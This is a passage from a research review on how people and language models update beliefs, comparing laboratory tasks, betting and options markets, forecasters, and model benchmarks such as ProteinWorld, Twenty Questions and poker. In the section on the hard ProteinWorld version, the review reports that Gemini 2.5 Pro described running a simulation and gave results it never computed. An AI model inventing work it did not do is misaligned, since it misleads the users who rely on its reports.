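In most bag experiments every ball is informative, whereas a real case file is full of details that favour no explanation. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, gave 379 participants at the University of Siena evidence with the same statistical structure in three forms. In the first, 139 participants saw balls drawn from one of two urns. In the second, 128 read clues about a series of thefts with two suspects. Each of ten rounds had a 45% chance of evidence for the true answer, a 30% chance of evidence for the false one and a 25% chance of something useless, which was a white ball in the urn task and a detail such as the mayor's offer of a reward in the story. The remaining 112 participants read the same story, but a message that there was no new information replaced each useless detail. All participants knew the probabilities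 and earned money for accurate beliefs.

A Bayesian would ignore the useless items. Participants changed their beliefs after 76% of the useless clues in the story, 64% of the white balls and 62% of the no-information messages. The average change was 14, 10 and 5 percentage points respectively. Many participants went back to exactly 50%, even when the earlier clues had strongly favoured one suspect. A rule that resets the belief in this way best described 37% of the people who read the full story, 22% of the urn group and 9% of the group that received no useless details. In the first two groups, participants' answers after a reset were consistent with starting again from 50%, so the resets were probably not just careless reports. In a simulation by Albertazzi and colleagues, a typical reader of the full story needed 74 rounds to become 95% sure of either suspect, compared with 40 for a Bayesian.

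Participants who read the story without useless details handled informative clues about as well as the urn group. The difference between the full story and the urns is also less clear than the overall figures suggest, because reset rates did not differ statistically significantly at any given balance of earlier evidence. Replacing useless details with an explicit message had a much clearer effect. A toy environment needs useless evidence to reveal this error, and adding white balls to the urns would reveal much of it without any story.

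All three groups also overreacted to informative evidence, including the people who saw only urns. In a regression planned before the experiment and reported in an appendix, the weight on a new signal was about 1.6 with urns and 2.2 with the full story, compared with Benjamin's average of 0.70 for a single draw. One possible reason is that each signal was weak, enough to move an even belief only to 60%. Participants also gave their previous belief only about 0.6 of its proper weight, so the effect of each signal faded as new ones arrived.

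### When nobody explains the process

Subjects in all these experiments knew how the evidence was generated. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) withheld this information from about half of their participants. The 377 participants, all US residents, looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw an AI system's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The researchers told 189 participants nothing about the system. They told the other 188 that it was right about 76% of the time, and reminded them with each verdict that it correctly classified about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21.

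This information made almost no difference to how people updated. When asked at the end how often the system had been right, the informed group said 68% on average and the uninformed group 67%. Both groups usually kept their first estimate (79% of cases overall).

Kovach and colleagues fitted a version of Grether's equation to all 60,252 pairs of estimates and found a weight of 0.51 on the system's verdict and 0.78 on the prior. These averages combine two opposite errors, although they look like the usual mix of underinference and base-rate neglect. When participants thought there was at most a 10% chance that someone was over 21 and the system said the person was, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 32%. Given the system's error rates, Bayes' rule would have raised it to only about 7%. When participants started between 40% and 50%, the same verdict raised their estimates by about 8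 points, compared with about 24 under Bayes' rule.

These Bayesian figures depend on the assumption that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, which is doubtful because both judged the same photograph. Without that assumption, we can't calculate exactly how far the participants should have moved. The pattern still fits Grether's equation poorly, since the equation implies small changes near 0% and 100%, where the largest changes occurred. A simpler rule, with one parameter instead of three, predicted new answers better. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if it already agrees with the verdict and otherwise move part of the way to 50%.

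The informed participants knew the system's error rates, but they still formed their first estimate from a face, without being told how much a wrinkle or a hairstyle should count. Their task therefore only partly resembled the one with the two bags, so their results don't establish that people update in the same way whether or not they know the generating process.

### Which findings survive

The size of people's measured bias does not carry over even from one laboratory task to another. The weights people place on evidence in these experiments range from 0.06 for sixty cards to 2.2 for a clue about a theft. Predicting the second weight from the first would require a theory of how the tasks differ.

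People still underinfer after payment and practice when they judge which of two states is true from several independent and fairly informative draws. They can overinfer instead when the signals are weak, when the question is about the future, or when the evidence contradicts a confident belief. Base-rate neglect appears in a wider range of tasks, including paid experiments and the stock-market story, but it was absent from the IQ experiment, and in a minority of bag experiments people gave base rates too much weight.

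The most stable result is that people's answers vary too little with the strength of the evidence. Benjamin separately estimated how much people respond to the proportion of balls of each colour, the sample size and the difference between the bags. A Bayesian would score 1 on each measure, but people scored 0.85, 0.41 and 0.39 respectively. The paid experiments gave similar results. A single average weight does not show that people respond to all three features, but too weakly. Researchers who want a laboratory result that might hold elsewhere should therefore vary the strength of the evidence and report how the answers change.

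Researchers have largely not tested whether people's ranking on one task carries over to another. Benjamin's meta-analysis can't show whether the people who did best with balls also did best on other tasks, because it uses each group's average or median answer. He notes that some researchers have begun to measure how different biases go together in the same person. The experiment on firms could help test this because the same participants answered both questions, but Fan and colleagues analysed the gap between the answers, not whether good diagnosticians were also good forecasters.

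## Whether people's laboratory biases appear outside the laboratory

If people respond too little to differences in the strength of evidence, they should give weak evidence too much weight and strong evidence too little. Hardly anyone tested this prediction for decades. Benjamin's review covered many experiments in which people saw a single draw from mirror-image bags, but in all of them the draw pointed to the right bag at least 60% of the time. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested much weaker evidence, then looked for the same pattern among basketball fans, sports bettors and traders in share options.

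### Knowing the direction but not the size

People often know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs, but not how far. A good poll improves a candidate's chances, but few voters could say by how much. Someone who knew only that the news was good would treat all good news as moderately strong, and so would overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. In Augenblick and colleagues' model, people also estimate how strong the evidence is, and their estimates are right on average. But they know these estimates are rough, so they adjust them towards the strength they expect evidence to have, and they make the same two errors, but smaller ones.

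The model defines strength, S, as the size of the log likelihood ratio, whichever way the evidence points. One ball from the 70/30 bags has a strength of 0.85. If strengths and people's estimates of them both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the average perceived strength is k × S^β, where k is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by the true strength gives the weight on the evidence:

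weight = k × S^(β − 1)

People would give all evidence the same weight if β were 1, and would treat all evidence as equally strong if it were 0. β is lower when their estimates are less reliable.

In the first experiment, a computer picked one of two decks at random and showed 500 online participants the suit of one card. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, usually in mirror-image proportions. The decks contained 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the proportions awkward to work out. Nearly everyone changed their beliefs in the right direction. We can calculate typical answers from the best-fitting values, which were 0.88 for k and 0.76 for β.

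| Correct answer | Weight on evidence | Answer implied by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.9 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.3 | 56.5% |
| 64% | 1.0 | 64% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 76% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

People overinferred from evidence weaker than about 64% and underinferred from stronger evidence, as in earlier experiments. The old conclusion that people underinfer therefore depended partly on which bags experimenters had chosen.

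When the two decks were identical, so the card meant nothing, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%. This need not contradict the Siena experiment, in which most people changed their beliefs after useless clues. Many people in Siena went back to 50%, and anyone who made that error in the card experiment would have given the correct answer.

A second experiment with another 500 participants also varied the prior, and the switch came at 68%. In both experiments, people's answers were closer to Bayes' rule if they had more practice or answered more consistently, as the model predicts.

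### Basketball fans

People may reason differently about things they know than about card problems, which resemble a mathematics exam. Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked 500 American basketball fans to judge which team would win a professional game. The fans saw the score with two minutes and forty seconds left in one of the four quarters, along with each team's chance of winning. They then revised these chances after each of the next four possessions, which ended in a basket or a miss. The researchers took the correct probabilities from a website that estimates them from past games.

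A basket near the end of the game is much stronger evidence than one near the start. The fans knew this but adjusted for it too little. They gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times their proper weight and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of theirs, switching from overweighting to underweighting around the third quarter.

The same pattern therefore appeared with cards and basketball, but the numbers differed. The fans' β was only 0.41 and their k was 0.40, which puts the switch at evidence strong enough to move a belief from 50% to about 55%. Evidence that should move a belief from 50% to 60% would get a weight of about 1.1 on the curve for the first card experiment and about 0.7 on the basketball curve. The strength of the evidence is therefore not enough to predict even the direction of the error. Some of the difference may come from errors in the website's estimates, since nobody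 knows the true probabilities, although the researchers got very similar figures from their own calculator.

### Judging beliefs without the right answer

Bettors may know about an injury or a tired player, so researchers can't say what probability a particular bettor should have reached. Augenblick and Rabin's test avoids this problem because it only checks whether the average movement in beliefs equals the average fall in uncertainty.

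Suppose a forecaster's probability for an event goes from 0.5 to 0.8, falls to 0.4, and reaches 1 when the event happens. Movement, the sum of squared changes, is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.61. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls by 0.25, from 0.25 to zero. The forecaster's beliefs moved more than twice as much as a Bayesian's would on average, but a Bayesian who received surprising news could have followed the same path. Movement averages 0.25 for Bayesians who start at 0.5 and eventually learn the answer. It can therefore exceed 5 at most one time in twenty, or the average would be too high. Augenblick and Rabin lower this limit to 2.69 with a more careful argument, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is about 1.31, still well above the forecaster's 0.61.

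A single path with little movement proves even less. A belief that rises from 50% to 100% one percentage point at a time has a total movement of only 0.005. A Bayesian's belief would follow this path half the time if each day brought either slightly good news or proof that the event would not happen.

The test becomes informative when it is applied to many paths. For a change from p to a new belief q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). This difference is positive whenever a belief moves back towards 50%, so the test measures whether beliefs return towards 50% too often. It can't detect an error in a belief that starts at exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

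Base-rate neglect makes beliefs move back towards 50%. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a hypothesis, gives that belief only 0.6 of its proper weight, and then sees mildly supportive evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Their belief should rise to 93% but falls to 85%. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) show in *Base-Rate Neglect* that the bias can weaken a belief even when the evidence supports it.

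Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Random reporting errors are an unlikely explanation, because they would typically have to be as large as 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%. Each person's excess movement was also fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, it had a correlation of 0.71 between the first and second halves of the year.

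However, the test doesn't show whether the forecasters gave too little weight to their priors or too much to new evidence. In a simulation with twenty pieces of evidence, each correct 75% of the time, giving the prior a weight of 0.95 instead of 1 produced 14% too much movement, and giving the evidence a weight of 1.15 produced 16% too much. Either error could explain the forecasters' 20% excess movement. That excess also can't be compared with the size of base-rate neglect in the laboratory, because the effect builds up with each revision and the forecasters made only about two forecasts per event on average.

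Betting markets came much closer to passing the test. On Betfair, an exchange where people bet against each other, the probabilities implied by the odds moved 4.6% too much during games, or 1.2% after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. The probabilities from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little, although they were well calibrated.

### Betting odds and share prices

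An average can be nearly perfect because errors cancel out. Augenblick and colleagues returned to the Betfair data, which covers about 260,000 games in five sports, and divided each game into 24 periods. Beliefs moved more than uncertainty fell early in games, and less later on. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it came for the fans.

The researchers then compared average movement with the average fall in uncertainty in each of the 24 periods. If beliefs followed Bayes' rule, plotting one against the other would give a line through zero with a slope of 1. In every sport the line started above zero, which indicates overreaction when there was little to learn. Its slope was below 1 in every sport, ranging from 0.81 in basketball to 0.95 in ice hockey.

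Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gave a similar result. Their prices imply how likely traders think it is that the index will finish within a given range on a fixed date. Across 955 dates between 1996 and 2018, the implied beliefs moved too much until about ten trading days before the date, then too little. The slope was 0.68, or 0.73 after adjusting for traders' dislike of risk.

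These results depend on several assumptions. Nobody can observe the strength of the news, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time remaining as a substitute. This is plausible for games and options with a fixed end, since a goal in the last minute usually settles more than one in the first, and uncertainty did fall faster near the end. They also had to treat prices as beliefs. Prices may react more strongly than individual bettors do, but this would explain the pattern only if the gap changed as the end approached. For options, adjusting for risk in dozens of ways barely changed the results.

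The hardest assumption to check is that the excess movement comes from misjudging the strength of news. Base-rate neglect and noise in prices also produce too much movement. Noise could account for the excess early in games, when real news is scarce, but it can't explain why beliefs moved too little at the end.

### Why the pattern carried over

The average weight people give to evidence depends on the mix of strong and weak evidence they see. Bag experiments mostly used strong evidence and found underinference. Options traders see months of weak news before a few decisive days, and their implied beliefs moved too much in total over the life of a contract. A prediction of underinference in this market, based on the bag experiments, would have been in the wrong direction.

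Researchers can partly solve this problem by measuring the weight at each strength of evidence, much as Pearl and Bareinboim would measure a drug's effect at each age. The solution is only partial because the weight at a given strength also differed between cards and basketball. The laboratory results correctly predicted that the weight would fall as evidence became stronger, but not how quickly it would fall or at what strength of evidence it would cross 1.

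The pattern probably carried over because, with cards, baskets and share prices alike, the direction of the news is obvious but its strength is hard to judge. The model should fail where this isn't true. People who can't tell which way the evidence points should react less to it, so they will tend to underinfer even when it is weak. People may also ignore very weak evidence altogether, or misjudge strength in a consistent way.

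There is some independent evidence that stronger news produces more underreaction. Many studies have found that share prices react too little to company earnings announcements, which are strong news about a firm's near future, while the market as a whole seems to fluctuate too much. Augenblick and colleagues suggest their theory could explain both, but they did not test this directly.

### Stakes, experience and other biases

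Economists have long disagreed about how far laboratory results apply elsewhere, though much of the argument concerns generosity rather than beliefs. In a 2023 draft of their paper, Augenblick and colleagues gave two reasons why biases in beliefs might not appear outside the laboratory. People might correct their biases when more money is at stake (they cited Steven Levitt and John List), and experience with a setting might bring beliefs closer to the truth (they cited other work by List). The market results suggest that neither higher stakes nor experience removes the pattern, since traders risk their own money and many trade often.

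List, who helped popularise field experiments in economics, defends laboratory experiments in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (2026). He argues that laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities, and that researchers are wrong to treat them as rival estimates of the same one. On this view, a weight of 0.8 on a playing card doesn't confirm a slope of 0.8 in a betting market just because the numbers match. List also cites an analysis of 86 studies in which differences in experimental design and statistical analysis affected results more than differences between participants. If this holds for beliefs, replacing students with traders would change the results less than replacing cards with prices.

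List prefers field evidence in which researchers change something in people's ordinary lives without their knowing that they are in a study. This work includes no such evidence. The volunteers knew that researchers were collecting their forecasts. Nobody varied the news that reached the markets, so early and late trading may differ in other ways that affect prices.

The evidence on base-rate neglect is less consistent. In the second card experiment and among the basketball fans, people gave the prior a weight of at least 0.94, much closer to 1 than Benjamin's average of 0.60 for bag experiments. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people may make better use of beliefs they formed themselves than of beliefs an experimenter gives them. This might explain the fans' result, since after the first possession they were revising their own estimates, but it can't explain the card result, because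 the experimenters supplied every prior. However, they varied the prior by changing the number of decks, which may have made it easier to understand.

Professionals can neglect base rates too. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites older studies in which doctors, nurses and statisticians did so. The forecasters' excess movement is consistent with the same bias, but the simulation showed that it doesn't establish it.

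None of these studies tests the gambler's fallacy, which concerns beliefs about the next in a series of independent events. The movement test measures how a belief about a single event changes as news arrives. Casinos and lotteries are better places to look for the fallacy.

### Good forecasters take laboratory tests

Even if the size of a bias changes between settings, the people who reason best in the laboratory might still reason best elsewhere. To investigate this, Mellers and colleagues gave laboratory tests to people who had already forecast accurately. A US intelligence research agency had sponsored tournaments in which thousands of people predicted world events, and each year the organisers designated the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Mellers and colleagues compared them with less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments and with undergraduates. The first survey had 173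 superforecasters, 75 less accurate forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186 respectively.

The second survey included five problems with exact Bayesian answers. In one, someone rolls a die, then draws a ball from urn A if it lands on 1 and from urn B otherwise. Urn A has two black balls and one white, and urn B has one black and two white. The ball is black, so the probability that it came from urn A is 2/7, or 29%. The table shows the percentage of each group who came within one percentage point of the correct answer.

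| Problem | Correct answer | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die and urns | 29% | 34 | 13 | 5 |
| Cracked engine part | 47% | 46 | 19 | 6 |
| Breast cancer test | 8% | 40 | 18 | 11 |
| Two cookie jars | 60% | 55 | 28 | 28 |
| HIV test | 20% | 78 | 49 | 44 |

Superforecasters did best on every problem, which supports the idea that groups rank the same way on laboratory problems as in real forecasting. Yet two-thirds of them failed the urn problem, so people can fail it and still be excellent forecasters. Superforecasters who got a problem wrong were generally about as far off as other people who got it wrong. Their advantage seems to be that more of them knew or applied Bayes' rule, rather than that they had a better feel for probabilities.

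The first survey tested coherence in other ways. When participants had to choose between two medical tests, 77% of superforecasters chose the more informative one, compared with 63% of other forecasters and 54% of students. The groups did not differ significantly on a problem about which facts to collect before identifying an enemy.

Mellers and colleagues also asked what numbers people attached to words such as "likely" and "doubtful" in statements about current events. They measured consistency partly by how narrow a range of meanings people gave each word, and discrimination by the distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Superforecasters generally gave narrower ranges and always put more distance between the two phrases than other people did. But their interpretations depended on the event being described about as much as other people's did, and a wide gap between two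 phrases is only weak evidence of good judgment.

A combined score on all the tests correlated 0.46 with being a superforecaster in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for the tests' unreliability raised these correlations to 0.73 and above 0.8. Because the surveys compared an elite with much weaker groups, the correlations probably overstate how well the tests would rank ordinary people. Most earlier studies found only weak links between coherence and accuracy, but several studies have made group forecasts more accurate, in some cases by more than 30%, by giving more weight to people who did well on coherence tests.

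The groups also differed in ways other than forecasting skill. Superforecasters were highly educated, and some had training in probability. They worked in teams, while the other forecasters worked alone and received no training. Only about half to two-thirds of the forecasters invited to each survey responded. Intelligence may explain some of the link, because superforecasters scored higher on intelligence tests than the average forecaster. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) also found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy.

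More recent studies give people tests and measure how well the scores predict the accuracy of their forecasts. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a set of tests that included a version of Phillips and Edwards's updating task and the Adult Decision Making Competence test, which measures several kinds of decision skill. With 170 people in one study and more than 1,000 in another, they developed a way to choose the most informative tests for each person. Scores on the selected tests were closely related to accuracy on forecasts the researchers had not used to choose the tests. But the method gives each person a single score for overall ability, so this doesn't show that the updating task in particular predicts forecasting accuracy.

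*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that explains 75% of the differences in forecasting accuracy between people. The test includes real forecasting questions, so the 75% figure does not measure how well toy tasks alone predict accuracy. Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates predicted accuracy even after the researchers controlled for traditional measures of intelligence, so general intelligence does not fully account for the link between laboratory skill and forecasting.

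## Language models scored against an exact posterior

Researchers can control how a language model answers more closely than they can with a person. They can make it answer without reasoning first, give it a programming tool, or repeat a question in a new conversation, where it has no record of its earlier answer. In a toy environment, these changes can turn a very poor score into a nearly perfect one, even though the correct posterior stays the same.

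### Coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B. They gave each model an unfinished sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and recorded the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word, rather than asking the model for its belief. Every model favoured heads. This is a bad prior for a coin, though it may be a reasonable guess about text if people who write about coin flips mention heads more often.

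Models trained only to continue text generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever coin bias the prompt stated. Versions with extra training to follow instructions did somewhat better, mainly when the stated bias was close to 0% or 100%. Showing the models example flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, although even a hundred did not bring Llama 3.1 8B's predictions all the way to the true bias.

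Gupta and colleagues then showed the models 100 flips of a coin that changed halfway through from 75% heads to 25%. The models' predictions changed much as those of a Bayesian who gradually forgot old flips would. Each new flip multiplied the weight of all earlier flips by a factor, f, which ranged from 0.31 for one version of Gemma 2 to 0.91 for one version of Mistral 7B. This limits the total weight of all flips to that of 1/(1 − f) new ones, which is about eight for Llama 3.1 8B (f = 0.88) and about two for its instruction-trained version (f = 0.47).

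Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly update like Bayesians and that most of their error comes from poor priors. The coin's bias changed, and the prompt gave the models the flips but not the rule behind them, so no single rate of forgetting was correct. Winkler and Murphy's argument that people are sensible to discount old evidence if the process may have changed also applies to these models. Gupta and colleagues would be too generous to the models if the bias were fixed, since a model that remembers two flips out of a hundred would then be ignoring almost all the evidence.

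### An invented world of proteins

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) specified the rule completely and used invented worlds to avoid familiar material such as coins. In its environment, ProteinWorld, a model must identify a fictional protein from the results of fictional experiments. Each world has eight proteins, eight hidden attributes and six experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each protein, the distribution of each attribute and the way each experiment works. After every result, the model states a probability for each protein. Filbry and colleagues generated five worlds and used each protein in each world once as the hidden answer, for 40 runs per model.

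In the simple version, each attribute follows a bell curve with a known mean and variance for each protein, and each experiment reveals one attribute exactly. In one small example, four proteins are initially equally likely, and an experiment measures a "helix-torsion index" of −1.47. The index averages −0.78 for Xylocorein and 0.94 for Nebulase. The result is about 29 times as likely for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two proteins. The correct probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.967.

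Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. The correct odds are almost the same as in the twelve-ball problem, so we can compare the answers. Gemma's answer without reasoning implies a weight of about 0.17 on the evidence, compared with 0.32 for a person who answers 75% in the twelve-ball problem.

Filbry and colleagues scored the models by their KL divergence from an oracle, a program that applies Bayes' rule to the same evidence. If p is the oracle's probability for a hypothesis and q is the model's, the divergence is:

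KL = sum over all hypotheses of p × log(p/q)

A divergence of zero means the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, Gemma's first answer scores 0.32 and its second scores zero. The measure heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible. The researchers chose it because ruling out a true hypothesis too early can do more damage to a scientific investigation than keeping a false one too long.

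Five models took the simple test without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 35B and two versions of Gemma 4. All diverged substantially from the oracle after only a few experiments. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability, while the weaker models did no better than guessing.

The three newer models could also reason before answering, and with reasoning their divergence stayed close to zero however many results they had seen. They worked out the likelihood of the result for each protein, applied the prior and made the probabilities add up to one. Most remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off at the model's length limit. The models also wrote thousands of words rechecking answers that were already correct, which would be expensive in a long investigation.

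To measure how much the errors affected an investigation, Filbry and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to the true protein with that of an oracle running its own investigation. In both cases, a program chose the experiment that should reduce uncertainty the most, given the current beliefs. A model with wrong beliefs therefore also got less useful experiments, but the test measures the effect of those beliefs separately from the effect of bad decisions. Without reasoning, every model eventually fell more than 30 percentage points behind the oracle, but Gemma 4 31B matched it when it used reasoning.

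### When no formula gives the answer

In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another, and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. No formula gives the posterior, so the oracle estimates it from 30,000 random samples for each protein. The table shows how Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one problem with four proteins and two experimental results.

| Protein | Oracle | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
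|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified random simulation as the right method. It then described running a simulation and reported the results, although it had no way to run one. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from each protein's average attributes, which led it to rule out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the answer. Gemma 4 31B went straight to a rough approximation without inventing a simulation.

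Even the ranking of these two wrong answers depends on the metric. By KL divergence, the invented simulation scores about 1.1 and the rough approximation about 4.9, because the approximation assigns zero probability to two options that are still possible. The divergence would otherwise be infinite, so Filbry and colleagues replace zeros with one in a million. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, reverses the ranking, with 0.59 for the invented simulation and 0.42 for the approximation. Gupta and colleagues used total variation distance for their coins, so their scores are not comparable with Filbry and colleagues' KL scores.

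When Gemini could run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and came within 0.014 of the oracle on every protein. Over the full set of runs, it matched the oracle in both its beliefs and the probability it gave to the true protein. This result comes from one model, but it shows that a model can fail a test badly because it lacks a tool that many deployed agents have.

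### Twenty Questions

A ProteinWorld prompt lists every possible answer, but real problems rarely come with such a list. Filbry and colleagues therefore also used Twenty Questions, in which a model has to identify one of 40 hidden animals by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions. The model doesn't see the list of 40, so it proposes its own candidates, drops those that no longer fit and adds new ones.

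Nobody can specify the true probability that "Does it swim?" will get a yes for a yak, so the researchers asked the model how likely each candidate was to produce each answer and built the oracle from these judgments. The oracle shows what the model should believe if its own judgments are right. A model that is wrong about yaks can still match the oracle perfectly, so a low divergence shows that the model's beliefs are consistent with its own judgments, not that they are accurate.

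Without reasoning, the models were inconsistent after a few questions, and the weaker ones hardly ever identified the animal. Reasoning helped all three newer models, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The models succeeded much more fully in the simple protein world, where they had every number they needed. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* describes a similar weakness in Qwen3 models, based on how the probability they gave to the true answer changed during a game of Twenty Questions.

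### One conversation or several

Before comparing the models with an oracle, Filbry and colleagues checked whether the models' probabilities were coherent. They took questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and tested the answers against three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, an event should be at least as likely as any narrower event it includes, and rewording a question should not change the answer. Anyone whose probabilities break these rules can be led to accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

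The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B about ten scenarios of each kind. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models contradicted themselves in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini, for example, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When they asked the questions one after another in the same conversation, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario out of 30 for Gemma.

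The first figure probably makes the models look worse than they are. Even a tiny difference counts as a contradiction, and the models' answers vary randomly between conversations. Some of the rewordings also change the meaning slightly, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The second figure is probably too favorable, because a model that can see it has just answered 35% can get 65% for the opposite event by subtraction.

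ProteinWorld puts the prior and all the evidence into one conversation, so good results there don't show that a model will hold the same beliefs in a later conversation. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems for scientific research should keep an explicit record of their beliefs and carry it between conversations.

### Better inference, worse prediction

People who judged firms in Fan and colleagues' experiment used different shortcuts for diagnosis and forecasting. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found a different kind of gap in seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, the prompt described four types of film viewer by their average rating for each film, with the titles removed. The models then saw 50 ratings from a new viewer, one at a time. They had to infer the viewer's type and predict their rating of another film.

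The table shows the average total variation distance from the correct distribution, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| Model | Viewer's type | Rating of another film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |

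The three best models at inferring the hidden type were the three worst at predicting the rating, and vice versa. Choosing a model by how well it inferred hidden types would therefore have given poor rating predictions, even though both tasks used the same viewers and evidence.

The larger models may have lost points by being too confident. In a separate task with biased coins, the smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' went too far towards 0% or 100%. If the correct distribution spreads a film's rating over several values, a vague answer can be closer to it than a confident one. On a more lenient measure, the error in the average predicted rating, many models did improve as they saw more ratings. Reminding a model of the type it had found most likely also helped in some cases.

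Two features of the test made the models look worse. The reference calculation used each type's full range of ratings for every film, but the prompt gave only averages, so even a perfect reasoner would not have matched it. Samanta and colleagues also read the models' beliefs from the probabilities of answer letters such as "A" and "B", so the models could not reason before answering. In ProteinWorld, newer models made large errors when they answered this way but did very well once they could reason.

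### Poker

Poker adds an opponent whose bets are evidence about hidden cards. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B during two-player games and compared them with two oracles, one that used only the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions.

Llama's beliefs were slightly closer to the first oracle, so the model seems to have made little good use of the betting. It gave very weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%, which Ilanyan and Jain describe as severe base-rate neglect. Its updates were three to six times too large and similar in size each time, almost regardless of the strength of the evidence. Their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06.

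People in laboratory experiments also respond too little to the strength of evidence, but they do respond to it. The comparison with people may be unfair to the model, because the oracle's calculation from bets depends on an assumed strategy for the opponent. A player who assumed a different strategy would draw different conclusions from the same bet, so some of the error may come from mistaken assumptions about the opponent rather than bad updating.

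### Matching the test to the system in use

Reasoning doesn't improve every skill equally. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others showed red half the time. Players pressed between two and fifteen times, with some buttons blocked on each turn, and then named the biased button. An optimal player would name it correctly in 67.8% of games. People did so in about 61%, about the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini.

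The researchers separated losses due to bad conclusions from losses due to badly chosen presses by calculating how often each player would have won if it had drawn the best conclusion from the evidence it collected. Across eight models, more extensive reasoning reduced the losses from bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points, but those from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its presses less well than people did. Guiomar and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with and without extended reasoning. After fifteen presses, the button it named had an 80% chance of being the right one with extended reasoning and a 52% chance without it. A developer who tested only conclusions would overestimate how much reasoning helps an agent that also has to choose its evidence, such as which log file to open next.

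Presenting evidence through conversation can also affect a model's judgment. In a medical task from BayesBench, seven models judged how urgently a patient needed care. Five of them assigned 5 to 17 percentage points less probability to the correct level of urgency when a simulated patient talked to them than when they read the symptoms. The two largest models showed no clear effect. The patient in this comparison reported the symptoms accurately, so exaggeration doesn't explain the difference.

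The order of the questions can change a model's answer. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They then revealed that one of the two had recently performed surgery. When Claude first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, it gave a 100% probability in all 210 trials that this person was the doctor. When it made those estimates last, its median probability was 95%. Both models almost always estimated that no nurses perform surgery, and 100% is the only answer consistent with that estimate.

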